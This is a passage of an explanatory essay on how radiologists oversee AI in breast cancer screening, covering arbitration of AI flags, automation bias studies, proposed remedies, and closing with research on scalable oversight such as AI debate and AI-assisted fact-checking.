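In the last group, the arbiters correctly judged that there was nothing suspicious inside the AI's box. The study counts the AI as correct because the woman did have cancer, but the AI had not shown where it was. A recall might still have led to the tumour if the clinic had examined the whole breast, since Kelly and colleagues found that when the same AI flagged a woman with a later cancer, it chose the correct breast more than 85% of the time. But an arbiter can't be expected to recall a woman because of a box they have correctly judged to be empty.

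Misplaced marks seem to be a particular problem with early cancers. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025), an AI failed to locate only 4% of the malignant lesions in a test set. Google's system flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers, but only 16% and 15% in the right place. Much of the AI's lead before arbitration was therefore less useful than it appeared. Some of the human readers' flags may also have been misplaced, but Warren and colleagues could not check them in the same way because many of the old records didn't give a location.

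Warren and colleagues suggest that extra false marks can distract arbiters and may have contributed to some of the other overrides. The overruled cancers averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the overruled group includes the 36 women for whom every mark was false by definition.

Earlier mammograms mattered more. Three quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all the women in the AI arm's arbitrations. The arbiters reported that the earlier images had changed their decision in about two thirds of those cases, or around half of the 93. The AI had not seen these images. Human arbiters usually benefit from consulting them, and in the Aberdeen study, where AI checked mammograms after two humans had read them, this comparison was the arbiters' most common reason for rejecting a false alarm.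 However, a slow-growing cancer can look much the same as it did three years before, so arbiters can wrongly dismiss it because it has not changed.

It is also uncertain how many of these women a recall would have helped. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025) examined interval cancers in a Swiss programme that had used only human readers. In 26.1% of these cases, radiologists had noticed something and discussed it at a consensus conference. They had recalled about half of those women for further tests, which found no cancer. So panels dismiss some cancers even without AI, and a recall can come too early for a clinic to confirm the disease.

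The arbiters' judgement was most likely at fault for the 24 women for whom the AI marked the cancer and nothing else. At most, it was at fault for the 48 for whom the AI marked at least one cancer correctly, plus any of the nine women without a recorded location for whom the AI did the same. Better arbitration might therefore have caught the cancer in between a quarter and a little over half of the 93 women. Counting only correctly marked cancers also raises the number of false alarms cleared per missed cancer. The arbiters cleared nearly 50 false alarms for each of the 48 women they could have recalled for the right reason.

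*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own summary of the research, concludes that researchers should work on experts' trust in AI and on explaining its results. Explanations could help with the 24, but more trust would have been misplaced for the 36 unless the AI had first become better at locating what it detects.

### Does it matter who raised the alarm?

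The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study offers some evidence that panels hold an AI to a stricter standard than they do a colleague. Its consensus panels knew whether a flag came from a radiologist or the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* (2025), the panels recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist.

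For every 1,000 flags from radiologists, the panels recalled about 142 women and found five cancers. For every 1,000 flags from the AI, they recalled 46 women and found ten. This suggests that the panels should have accepted more of the AI's flags and fewer of the radiologists', but the figures don't prove it. The panels may have picked out the few obvious cancers among the AI's flags and left only false alarms. Follow-up of the women they cleared will settle the question.

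An experiment can separate the effect of a flag's source from the effect of its quality. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists in Strasbourg to act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, the second reader saw boxes drawn by either one of five other radiologists or a commercial AI, chosen at random. All the boxes looked the same, but in a random half of the cases the researchers revealed whether a human or an AI had drawn them. The second reader could accept, remove or add boxes, and their decision was final. The study produced 1,760 double readings, counting each breast separately.

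This AI was a worse first reader than the radiologists. The researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and it did, at 83.6% against 84.3%. But its specificity was only 71.5%, against 84.5%. The final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

The second readers nevertheless handled the AI's mistakes better. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first. Sossavi and colleagues think the second readers scrutinized the AI more closely, and that the difference came mainly from correcting its false alarms. Alternatively, the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. A radiologist who wrongly flags something has usually seen a feature that might worry another radiologist, whereas 23 of the AI's 304 false marks surrounded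 tissue that two experts later judged normal.

Second readers also did better when told who had drawn the boxes. They corrected an error in 19.1% of readings, up from 13.6%, and their final decisions became more accurate. These percentages include readings with no error to correct. Of the 446 first-reader errors in the experiment, second readers corrected 213, or 48%. They had received a one-page summary of how well the AI performs and how it commonly fails, so when they knew the source, they knew which mistakes to expect. The experiment doesn't show whether naming the source would have helped without that summary.

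In 13 readings, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the first reader had correctly marked. The first reader was the AI in all 13. Most of the cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries (areas that look denser than the same part of the other breast), with a median size of 11 mm. In six of the readings, the second reader did not know the mark came from the AI, so prejudice against AI cannot explain every dismissal. The marks themselves may have been less convincing, perhaps because there were false alarms beside them or the boxes fitted the lesion badly. The AI may also mark fainter cancers than humans do.

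The setting limits how far these rates apply to ordinary screening. Nearly two in five of the women had cancer, which makes readers more alert than usual, and nobody had access to earlier mammograms. If the results held in a normal population, the readers would recall 17% to 21% of women, about four or five times the rate at the two London services. The comparisons between randomly assigned conditions are more reliable than the rates.

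### The skills an arbiter needs

When an arbiter sees almost nothing inside the box an AI has drawn on a mammogram, they still have to decide whether to recall the woman. That requires a sense of how often such findings prove to be cancer, and of how many healthy women it is reasonable to alarm to catch one cancer. Public Health England held that readers acquire this through experience, case reviews, and assessment clinics, where they see the results of further tests. Its guidance required arbiters to take part in those clinics, have at least two years' experience, and read more than 5,000 women's films a year.

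The guidance emphasised specificity, which made sense when there were few additional cancers for arbiters to dismiss by mistake. In the London study, arbitration reduced sensitivity by 7.7 percentage points in the human arm and by 16.2 in the AI arm. Pairing a reader with an AI thus roughly doubles the sensitivity that depends on the arbiter, and a service that judges its arbiters only by how many false alarms they clear will not notice how much of that sensitivity they lose. Hackney points out in the doctoral thesis *Are there characteristics associated with higher performing breast units* that nobody has specified how sensitive and specific a third reader should be.

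Human readers also judge by comparing a woman's images over time, and an arbiter needs to know when that comparison is informative. At a first screen there are no earlier images to compare, and human readers raise many more false alarms than at later screens. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI did best at first screens. It flagged 7.1% of women, against 11.8% for the first human reader, and detected slightly more cancers (10.0 per 1,000 women against 9.2). At later screens it still detected the most cancers but also flagged the most women. An arbiter should therefore give the AI's opinion more weight at a first screen than at a fourth. By then, earlier images may show that a shadow has not changed, and the AI did not have that evidence.

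Arbiters also need to know what the AI often gets wrong. Sossavi and colleagues had two experts classify every AI mark by type of finding, then recorded how often second readers removed the false ones. Macrocalcifications are coarse calcium deposits that are usually harmless, while microcalcifications are fine specks that can be an early sign of cancer.

| Type of finding | AI marks that were false | False marks that second readers removed |
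|---|---|---|
| Macrocalcifications | 33 of 33 (100%) | 29 of 46 readings (63%) |
| Microcalcifications | 105 of 121 (87%) | 81 of 177 readings (46%) |
| Masses | 29 of 121 (24%) | 9 of 42 readings (21%) |

The readers were most likely to dismiss the kinds of mark that were most often wrong. This could be reliance judgement, with the readers applying what they knew of the AI, or ordinary reading skill, since a coarse calcification is easy to recognise as benign and a benign mass can look just like a malignant one. Either way, training has most to offer with microcalcifications, where readers left more than half of the false marks in place although nearly nine in ten marks were wrong. With masses, a general suspicion of the AI would do harm, because three quarters of its marks were right.

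The London readers' complaints about calcifications fit this pattern. Of the 21 who answered the survey, 12 thought the AI was unreliable when earlier images existed. Fifteen said they "somewhat" trusted it, the second-lowest of five options. That is reasonable when most of the system's flags are false, but a general level of trust doesn't help an arbiter decide which flags to believe.

### Learning from outcomes that arrive years later

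To learn which flags to believe, arbiters need to know how their decisions turned out. Like other screening readers, though, they hear quickly only about the women they recall. An arbiter who hears only these early results will see a steady run of needless recalls and may well become stricter about whom to recall.

One English service has shown that feedback can change how readers behave. Khan, Smith and Wason (2021), in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, report that some readers in Bradford had recalled more than 5% of women for years, despite mentoring. The readers who led assessment clinics had lower rates. The service asked those with high rates to review cases they had wanted to recall but later readers had judged normal. Their average recall rate fell from 5.3% to 4.7% when they read first, and from 5.6% to 3.9% when they read second, and the reduction lasted two years.

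There was no comparison group, and the abstract gives no figures for cancers missed. The exercise also taught readers to agree with their colleagues, who were not necessarily right. The same method could make arbiters worse at settling disputes with an AI. If they reviewed only flags that other arbiters had rejected, they would learn to reject the early cancers more confidently.

Arbiters also need to review the cancers found later. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2024) already requires radiologists to take part in reviews of interval cancers and to have access to follow-up data. A service could extend those reviews to include cancers found at the next screening round and the AI's original marks, with cases sorted by whether the AI had marked the right place. Arbiters could then see which of their overrides were mistakes and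 which were sound decisions with bad outcomes.

But such cases are scarce. At the rates in the London study, screening 25,000 women would produce about 58 later cancers that the AI had flagged, and only about half of those would have a mark in the right place. A dozen arbiters working in pairs would each have about five correctly marked cancers, and would learn of them up to three years late. A service also can't judge arbiters' decisions reliably from a small number of disputes. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that the share of disputes ending in a recall ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which two readers had disagreed, and varied most among pairs with few disputes.

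Archives can avoid this delay. Warren and colleagues assembled thousands of past disputes with known outcomes, and other services could run an AI over old mammograms in the same way. Arbiters could practise on a selection with far more early cancers than they would see at work, and learn the answer immediately after each decision. They would need to be told how rare these cancers are in routine screening, or they might recall too many women. No study has yet tested whether such practice would help arbiters tell early cancers from false alarms. Some of these cancers may look the same as harmless tissue to any human reader.

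### Changing the AI instead

If arbiters struggle with an AI's flags, a service could change the flags, most simply by adjusting the AI's threshold for flagging. When Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold of their live system, the share of women it flagged fell from 11.3% to 6.7% at one service and from 12.3% to 10% at the other. The first human readers were then recalling 4.7% of women at both services.

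Raising the AI's threshold for flagging a scan controls the workload, but it doesn't help an arbiter distinguish a cancer from a false alarm among the flags that remain. It may also remove the flags on the faintest cancers first, and these cancers are the main reason to want the AI's opinion. A lower threshold keeps more of those flags but gives arbiters more cases to review. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, found that AI raised recall rates in some programmes and reduced them in others. It attributes the difference to where each programme sets its threshold and how it settles disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. Programmes therefore have to choose their threshold and arbitration process together.

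A more selective change would use a different threshold for each type of finding. Lehnen and colleagues tested an AI as a third reader in Germany. In their study, none of the cancers was among the calcifications for which the AI gave the whole mammogram its top score but the area itself a fairly low one. They calculated that if the AI had stopped flagging these calcifications and had instead flagged masses that scored 9 out of 10, its sensitivity would have risen from 88.7% to 93.0%.

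This rule builds into the software what arbiters otherwise have to remember, that the AI flags calcium too readily. But it would not have reduced their work, because the AI would have flagged up to 1,759 women instead of 1,223, more than 100 additional cases for each of the five cancers gained. The two human readers had already found all five, so the change would matter only if the AI replaced one of those readers. Lehnen and colleagues also chose the rule after seeing which cases were cancer, so it may do less well on new patients.

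Warren and colleagues propose deeper changes. The AI could take earlier mammograms into account, show how confident it is in each box, and name the type of abnormality it has detected. A service could also send women straight to the clinic when the AI is very confident. Using earlier mammograms seems the most promising change because it addresses the arbiters' most common reason for disagreeing and might also reduce false alarms. Marking locations more accurately would deal with the 36 empty marks, which training arbiters could not have fixed. None of these changes has yet been tested with arbiters.

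On this evidence, a service should first improve the AI where its marks are misplaced or predictably false, then train arbiters for the disputes that remain. The training has to continue, because each change to the AI alters what its flags mean, and even a new X-ray machine can alter it. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 6.3% of women imaged on one manufacturer's older machine and 10.9% of those imaged on its replacement. Arbiters who had learned on the older machine how far to trust a flag would be too trusting on the newer one until somebody adjusted the threshold. They might then be too sceptical if nobody told them about the adjustment.

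## Catching errors the AI does not flag

An arbiter sees only the cases that somebody has flagged. Suppose an AI fails to mark a cancer on a mammogram, and the radiologist judges the woman healthy partly because there is no mark. Since the radiologist and the AI agree, nobody looks at the mammogram again.

Automation bias leads people to miss what the AI has not flagged (an error of omission) or to accept what it has wrongly flagged (an error of commission). Breast screening corrects errors of commission fairly quickly, because an arbiter or further tests at a clinic clear a woman who was wrongly flagged. An error of omission prompts no dispute or tests, so it comes to light only when the cancer is found between screening rounds or at the next one. By then it is hard to tell whether anyone could have seen the cancer on the earlier images.

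The problem arises when radiologists can see the AI's assessment while they decide, as with the risk scores in the Swedish MASAI trial and the "normal" tags in Germany.

### An experiment on cancers the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham measured the effect in ten readers from the NHS screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged the same 60 mammograms twice while a camera tracked their eyes, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial system, made by Lunit, that marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers picked cases on which the AI was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked areas on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

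| Share the median reader recalled | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 women whose cancer the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly marked | 79% | 61% |

The top row shows the main result, which the group published in full in *Radiology* in July 2026. The typical reader found about ten of the 14 cancers without the AI and five or six with it. Crowd workers also made fewer corrections when they saw an AI's suggested answers, but the readers in this study were specialists doing their own job.

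On the missed cancers, the readers also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot), at 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, so some readers probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it. Readers can also interpret an image correctly and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that trainee radiologists who had classified an image correctly changed their plan for the patient to fit a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time.

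The bottom row shows that specificity rose from 21% to 39% on mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers suggest that makers of AI should concentrate on avoiding misses, since readers may dismiss false marks by themselves. But the readers may have been following the AI here too, because the marks came with scores, and a low score can reassure. AuntMinnie gives the example of a healthy woman whose three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly recalled her without the AI, and two did with it. In an earlier Swedish study, the same company's software matched the specificity of an average screening radiologist at a threshold of 40. By that standard, this woman's scores indicated that she was probably healthy.

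Alternatively, the readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. If that explains the 18-point fall among healthy women, it could also account for more than half of the 32-point fall among women with cancer. Every reader worked without AI first, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It does show that experienced readers gave up many correct suspicions when the AI's results did not support them.

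### Less searching, more cancer found

Another eye-tracking study found that radiologists read mammograms more accurately with AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms had cancer. With AI, the radiologists' score for ranking cancers above healthy cases rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, though this difference could be due to chance.

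With the AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast, 9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%, and spent a second longer on the region of the tumour. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, but the same narrowing would be dangerous if the AI had left a cancer unmarked. Whether it helps on balance depends on how often that happens. If an AI marks nine cancers in ten, losing 32 points of sensitivity on the tenth lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. A gain of 3.6 points on the other nine makes up for that loss, so both studies can be right.

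In the Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), the loss was larger than the gain. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They used full double reading with consensus discussions, first without AI and six weeks later with it.

| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
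| Women flagged by at least one reader | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 78% | 69% |
| Specificity | 67% | 85% | 96% |

After the consensus discussions, the radiologists using the AI missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

Between the two sessions, the first and second readers dropped 168 suspicions and added six. Of the dropped suspicions, 57 concerned women who did have cancer. The readers usually stood by their suspicions against the AI when the evidence was strong. They had graded each mammogram on a five-point scale, and they dropped only 4% of the suspicions they had graded 4 or 5, but 39% of those they had graded 3. Early cancers rarely provide strong evidence, and detections of invasive cancers up to 15 mm fell from 134 to 119, while detections of larger ones fell from 134 to 128.

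Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish between two effects that are both called automation bias. An AI can pull readers towards its own operating point, so that they make more of one kind of error and fewer of the other, or it can lead them into more errors of every kind. Their results mostly fit the first effect. They think it could be useful, because it could make readers more consistent with each other and reduce false alarms among women at low risk. A screening service could accept that trade-off, provided it has counted the additional cancers its readers would miss.

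### Why test sets rich in cancer can mislead

In all these experiments, cancer was far more common than in screening, and readers behave differently when they expect to find it. The radiologists who originally screened the women in the Swedish study found 61% of the cancers, with a specificity of 98%. The study radiologists, reading without AI, found 81%, with a specificity of 67%. Nobody had told them that half the women had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised it and became more willing to recall women.

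*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this with the same cases in both settings. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, slowly enough to keep cancer at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one sitting. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in ordinary work, and the six missed 12% in the test. In the test, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work. The two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, but during ordinary work the radiologists believed the planted cases were real patients, which should have made them more careful.

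Laboratory experiments show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes one in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People seem to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and to demand more evidence before reporting one. Using AI to remove healthy women's mammograms won't help much. Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers on the hospital study, pointed out in an editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half of the mammograms raises the share to only 0.8%.

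The 32-point loss in the Nottingham experiment could be too high or too low for routine work. It may be too high because readers who recall about one woman in 25 at work would probably not find 71% of such difficult cancers without help, so they have less detection to lose. It may be too low because the AI in the experiment was wrong about 28 of 60 cases, which gave readers little reason to trust it. A reader in the German programme can see thousands of correct "normal" tags without meeting a wrong one, which gives them good reason to relax, and an experiment with 60 mammograms cannot reproduce that.

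### Does expertise protect the reader?

Experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but does not make them reliable at it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced chose correctly 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

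Experience may give better protection against false alarms. In the same experiment, the least experienced readers were the most easily led to overrate a harmless finding. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports something similar for brain scans on which an AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while the most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

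A study in Singapore covers both kinds of error. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) had 17 radiologists read 500 mammograms, half with cancer, and counted who was right when a reader and the AI disagreed. The first two rows below come directly from those counts. The other two combine the counts with the readers' sensitivity and specificity, which together imply that the AI missed 51 of the 250 cancers and wrongly flagged 23 of the 250 women without cancer.

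| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| Reader right | 45% | 37% | 33% |
| Cancers missed by the AI that the reader caught | 32% | 29% | 21% |
| False alarms by the AI that the reader rejected | 86% | 89% | 87% |

Here expertise made a difference on missed cancers but not on false alarms. Even the junior residents rejected nearly all the false alarms, probably because they seldom suspected cancer in healthy women. Their specificity was already 95% without the AI. Consultants caught 1.5 times as many of the AI's misses as juniors did, but they still missed two thirds of them, whereas they found about 80% of the cancers the AI had flagged. Part of that gap must be because cancers that are hard for the AI to detect are often hard for people too. The published figures don't include how many of the 51 cancers each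 group would have found without the AI, so we can't tell whether the consultants saw more or only deferred less to the AI.

All three groups were wrong in most of their disagreements with the AI, so they were less accurate with it than it was alone. This result also depends on the mix of cases. If the readers had behaved the same way in a population where 1% of women had cancer, most disagreements would have concerned healthy women, and consultants would have been right in about 81% of disagreements and juniors in 74%. Both groups would have looked like excellent overseers, even though consultants would still have caught only a third of the cancers that the AI missed, and juniors a fifth.

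One American study seems to suggest that specialist expertise matters less once readers have AI. With an AI-based workflow, 60 general radiologists detected 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, up from 3.76, according to Hall's *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (2026). Using the same workflow, 35 breast specialists detected 4.76 per 1,000, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The general radiologists also recalled a larger share of women, 10.4% compared with 9.06% before.

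But when the AI found a mammogram suspicious and the radiologist had not recalled the woman, a breast specialist reviewed the case, so the general radiologists' result partly reflects the specialists' skill. The study's lead author works for the company that makes the software, and the researchers had no data on cancers that appeared later. A detection rate counts only the cancers that somebody found, so it can rise because the AI flags more cancers, even as readers miss more of those it doesn't flag. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane compares this study with the Nottingham one and attributes their opposite results to the human reader. A simpler explanation is that the Nottingham group examined the AI's misses separately, which the American data did not allow.

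### Remedies that mainly change how cautious readers are

A service could lower the AI's threshold so that fewer cancers go unmarked. This would slow readers down, since the Nottingham readers took a median of 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over those with none. Lowering the threshold also has a limit, because the Nottingham AI already marked everything scoring 10 or more out of 100 and still missed 14 cancers. A lower threshold leaves fewer cancers for readers to find unaided, but it doesn't make readers better at finding them. It might even make them worse, because a mammogram with no marks would seem more reassuring.

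Warnings can similarly fail to help people find what the AI misses. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained students to find tumours pasted into mammograms. Of the images with a tumour, 60% had a red box in the right place, 20% had one in the wrong place and 20% had none. Telling students that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer made no difference. A stronger warning, that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored, reduced false alarms, and also reduced misses when the box was in the wrong place. It did not help students find tumours without a box. When only one image in ten contained a tumour, the stronger warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

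So the warning made students more sceptical of the computer's marks but no better at noticing what it had missed. The Strasbourg radiologists who learned which marks came from an AI, and how it tended to fail, also mostly corrected its visible marks. A hospital could hardly use the strong warning anyway, because it bought the AI for its staff to consult.

Radiologists in a small Italian study led by Filippo Pesapane caught more of the AI's errors when they saw a heatmap of the areas behind its recommendation. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category of suspicion. The six radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without heatmaps and 17.8% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. However, they always saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same 200 mammograms twice. Pesapane also warns in a commentary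 that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

Training people to search more thoroughly is hard. Many missed targets are in places where the searcher never looked, but showing people a record of their own eye movements did not improve their performance in one study (*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*).

People tend to miss rare targets, so another idea is to plant extra ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared ordinary double reading with a system in which only one person viewed each image and the time saved was spent on planted targets, with feedback. The planted images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the first experiment, people using this system took about 23 seconds to decide that an image was clear, instead of 13.5. They found more targets but also raised more false alarms,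 and their ability to tell images with targets from clear ones did not clearly improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to propose a clinical trial but decided against it.

Short bursts of frequent targets, again with feedback, have a somewhat better record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they were the only one of seven remedies in an earlier set of experiments to reduce misses, though they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe mention two later studies in which bursts also helped people who screen cervical smears and airport baggage tell targets from harmless items. The effect wears off within a few dozen images, so a screening reader would need a new burst several times a day.

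### Remedies that keep readers searching for themselves

The most common advice is to let readers form their own judgement before they see the AI's. Kunar tested this with students and the same kind of red boxes, in images of which one in ten contained a tumour. Students missed 29% of the tumours when the boxes appeared with the image, and 21% when they had to answer before seeing the boxes. False alarms did not change significantly. The benefit came from images in which the box was in the wrong place. Judging first made no detectable difference on tumours with no box, and on correctly marked tumours it raised the share missed from 6% to 11%, perhaps because students had already committed to an answer.

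Critics of this arrangement argue that readers who know the computer will check an image afterwards may search it less thoroughly, and Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people did so. Kunar thinks the overall fall in misses answers this objection. But a less thorough search would do harm when the computer fails to mark a tumour, and the students did not improve on those tumours.

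Wrong AI recommendations can mislead even people who have already made their own judgement. In the Italian study, radiologists who had already given a correct verdict changed it to match a wrong recommendation in 33.9% of cases, only slightly below the 36.1% rate when radiologists saw the recommendation from the start. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback after a first judgement lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

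A service could record the reader's first judgement and send the woman to arbitration whenever that judgement was to recall her, even if the reader changed their mind after seeing the AI's result. An arbiter could then review a suspicion that the reader would otherwise have dropped. In the Swedish study, this rule would have preserved the 168 suspicions that readers dropped, 57 of which were correct. A far smaller share would be correct in routine screening, so the rule would add to the arbiters' work. It would also fail if arbiters, like the reader, dismissed faint findings because the AI had not marked them.

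Hiding the AI's output from some readers, or on some cases, is the only one of these remedies that directly exercises unaided detection, because readers have to search the whole image themselves. But they may then miss tumours that the AI would have flagged, unless someone else reviews its flags. In another of Kunar's experiments, students could choose whether to see the AI's boxes and did so for only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the tumours, compared with 26% when the boxes always appeared, though their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. In some services, the AI's flags go to an arbiter after two humans have read the mammogram unaided, so flags that the readers never saw still get reviewed.

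A screening service whose readers normally see the AI's output could hide it on a random tenth of mammograms until the reader has given a verdict. This would show whether readers find fewer cancers with the AI's output than without it. A reader of 5,000 mammograms a year would see only about four cancers among the 500 read without AI, so the service would have to pool results from many readers over several years.

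Planted cases, used here to measure readers instead of keeping them alert, can answer the question sooner. The radiologists in the American hospital took the planted mammograms for routine work, and the researchers told them otherwise only if they tried to file an abnormal report. The researchers suggested that hospitals could use the method for regular audits. To test oversight of an AI, a service would plant old mammograms of women whose cancers the AI had missed, and show them with the AI's actual output. Each of the 14 radiologists saw only about eight planted cases in nine months, half of them with cancer. Eight cases are too few to judge one person, but across a large service they would add up to enough to show whether its readers still find cancers the AI does not mark.

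## Checking work the overseer could not have produced

A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading can look at the mammogram and form a separate opinion. Many people who oversee current models cannot do the same, because they approve proofs, programs and research that they could not have produced. They can catch errors only if checking the work takes less skill than producing it.

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper, but anyone who is given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. It is also true that no such pair exists for 8,053, but the obvious way to check this is to try dividing by each of the 24 primes up to 89, which is the same work as finding it out.

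Many of an overseer's judgments resemble the claim about 8,053. A radiologist who passes a mammogram is claiming that it shows no cancer, and a programmer who approves a program is claiming that it has no serious fault. Finding one cancer or one serious fault would refute the claim, but no single observation would confirm it. Checking is also hard when nobody has stated exactly what counts as right. An overseer can check 83 and 97 by multiplying them, but has no such calculation for whether a report answers the question a client had in mind.

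### Evidence without a verdict

Researchers hope to use AI to make difficult work easier for people to check, an aim they call scalable or amplified oversight. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an unreliable chatbot answered hard questions better than they did alone, and better than the chatbot did. Later results were mixed, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues describe in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner, helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

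Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, then tested which kinds of help work. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model and asked people recruited online to judge whether each was accurate. These people had passed a screening for general competence but were not trained fact-checkers. They could search the web, so they needed to find and recognise good evidence for a fact but didn't need to know it already. Careful human raters had supplied the correct labels.

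The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched for each, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI was correct on 87.7% of the sentences and the majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was correct 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human answer for those 280 and the AI's for the rest gave about 30 more correct answers than the AI alone and raised accuracy to 89.3%. Similar rules gained little or nothing in the later studies by Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, because the AI's confidence predicted its errors poorly there, whereas it predicted them fairly well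 in this study. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which overstates the gain somewhat, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

They next gave nine groups different parts of the AI's output, while a tenth group worked without help. The table compares some of the nine groups' results on the 280 sentences with the tenth group's.

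| What raters saw | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and quotations | 71.3% → 79.3% | No detectable change (61.5% → 64.0%) |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 71.3% → 86% | Worse |
| Two opposed cases, as in a debate | No detectable change | No detectable change |

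Only the search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best where the AI was right, but they lost that advantage by following the AI where it was wrong. The debate may have failed because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, and because the debate was twice as long as any other form of help, which may have led raters to ignore it.

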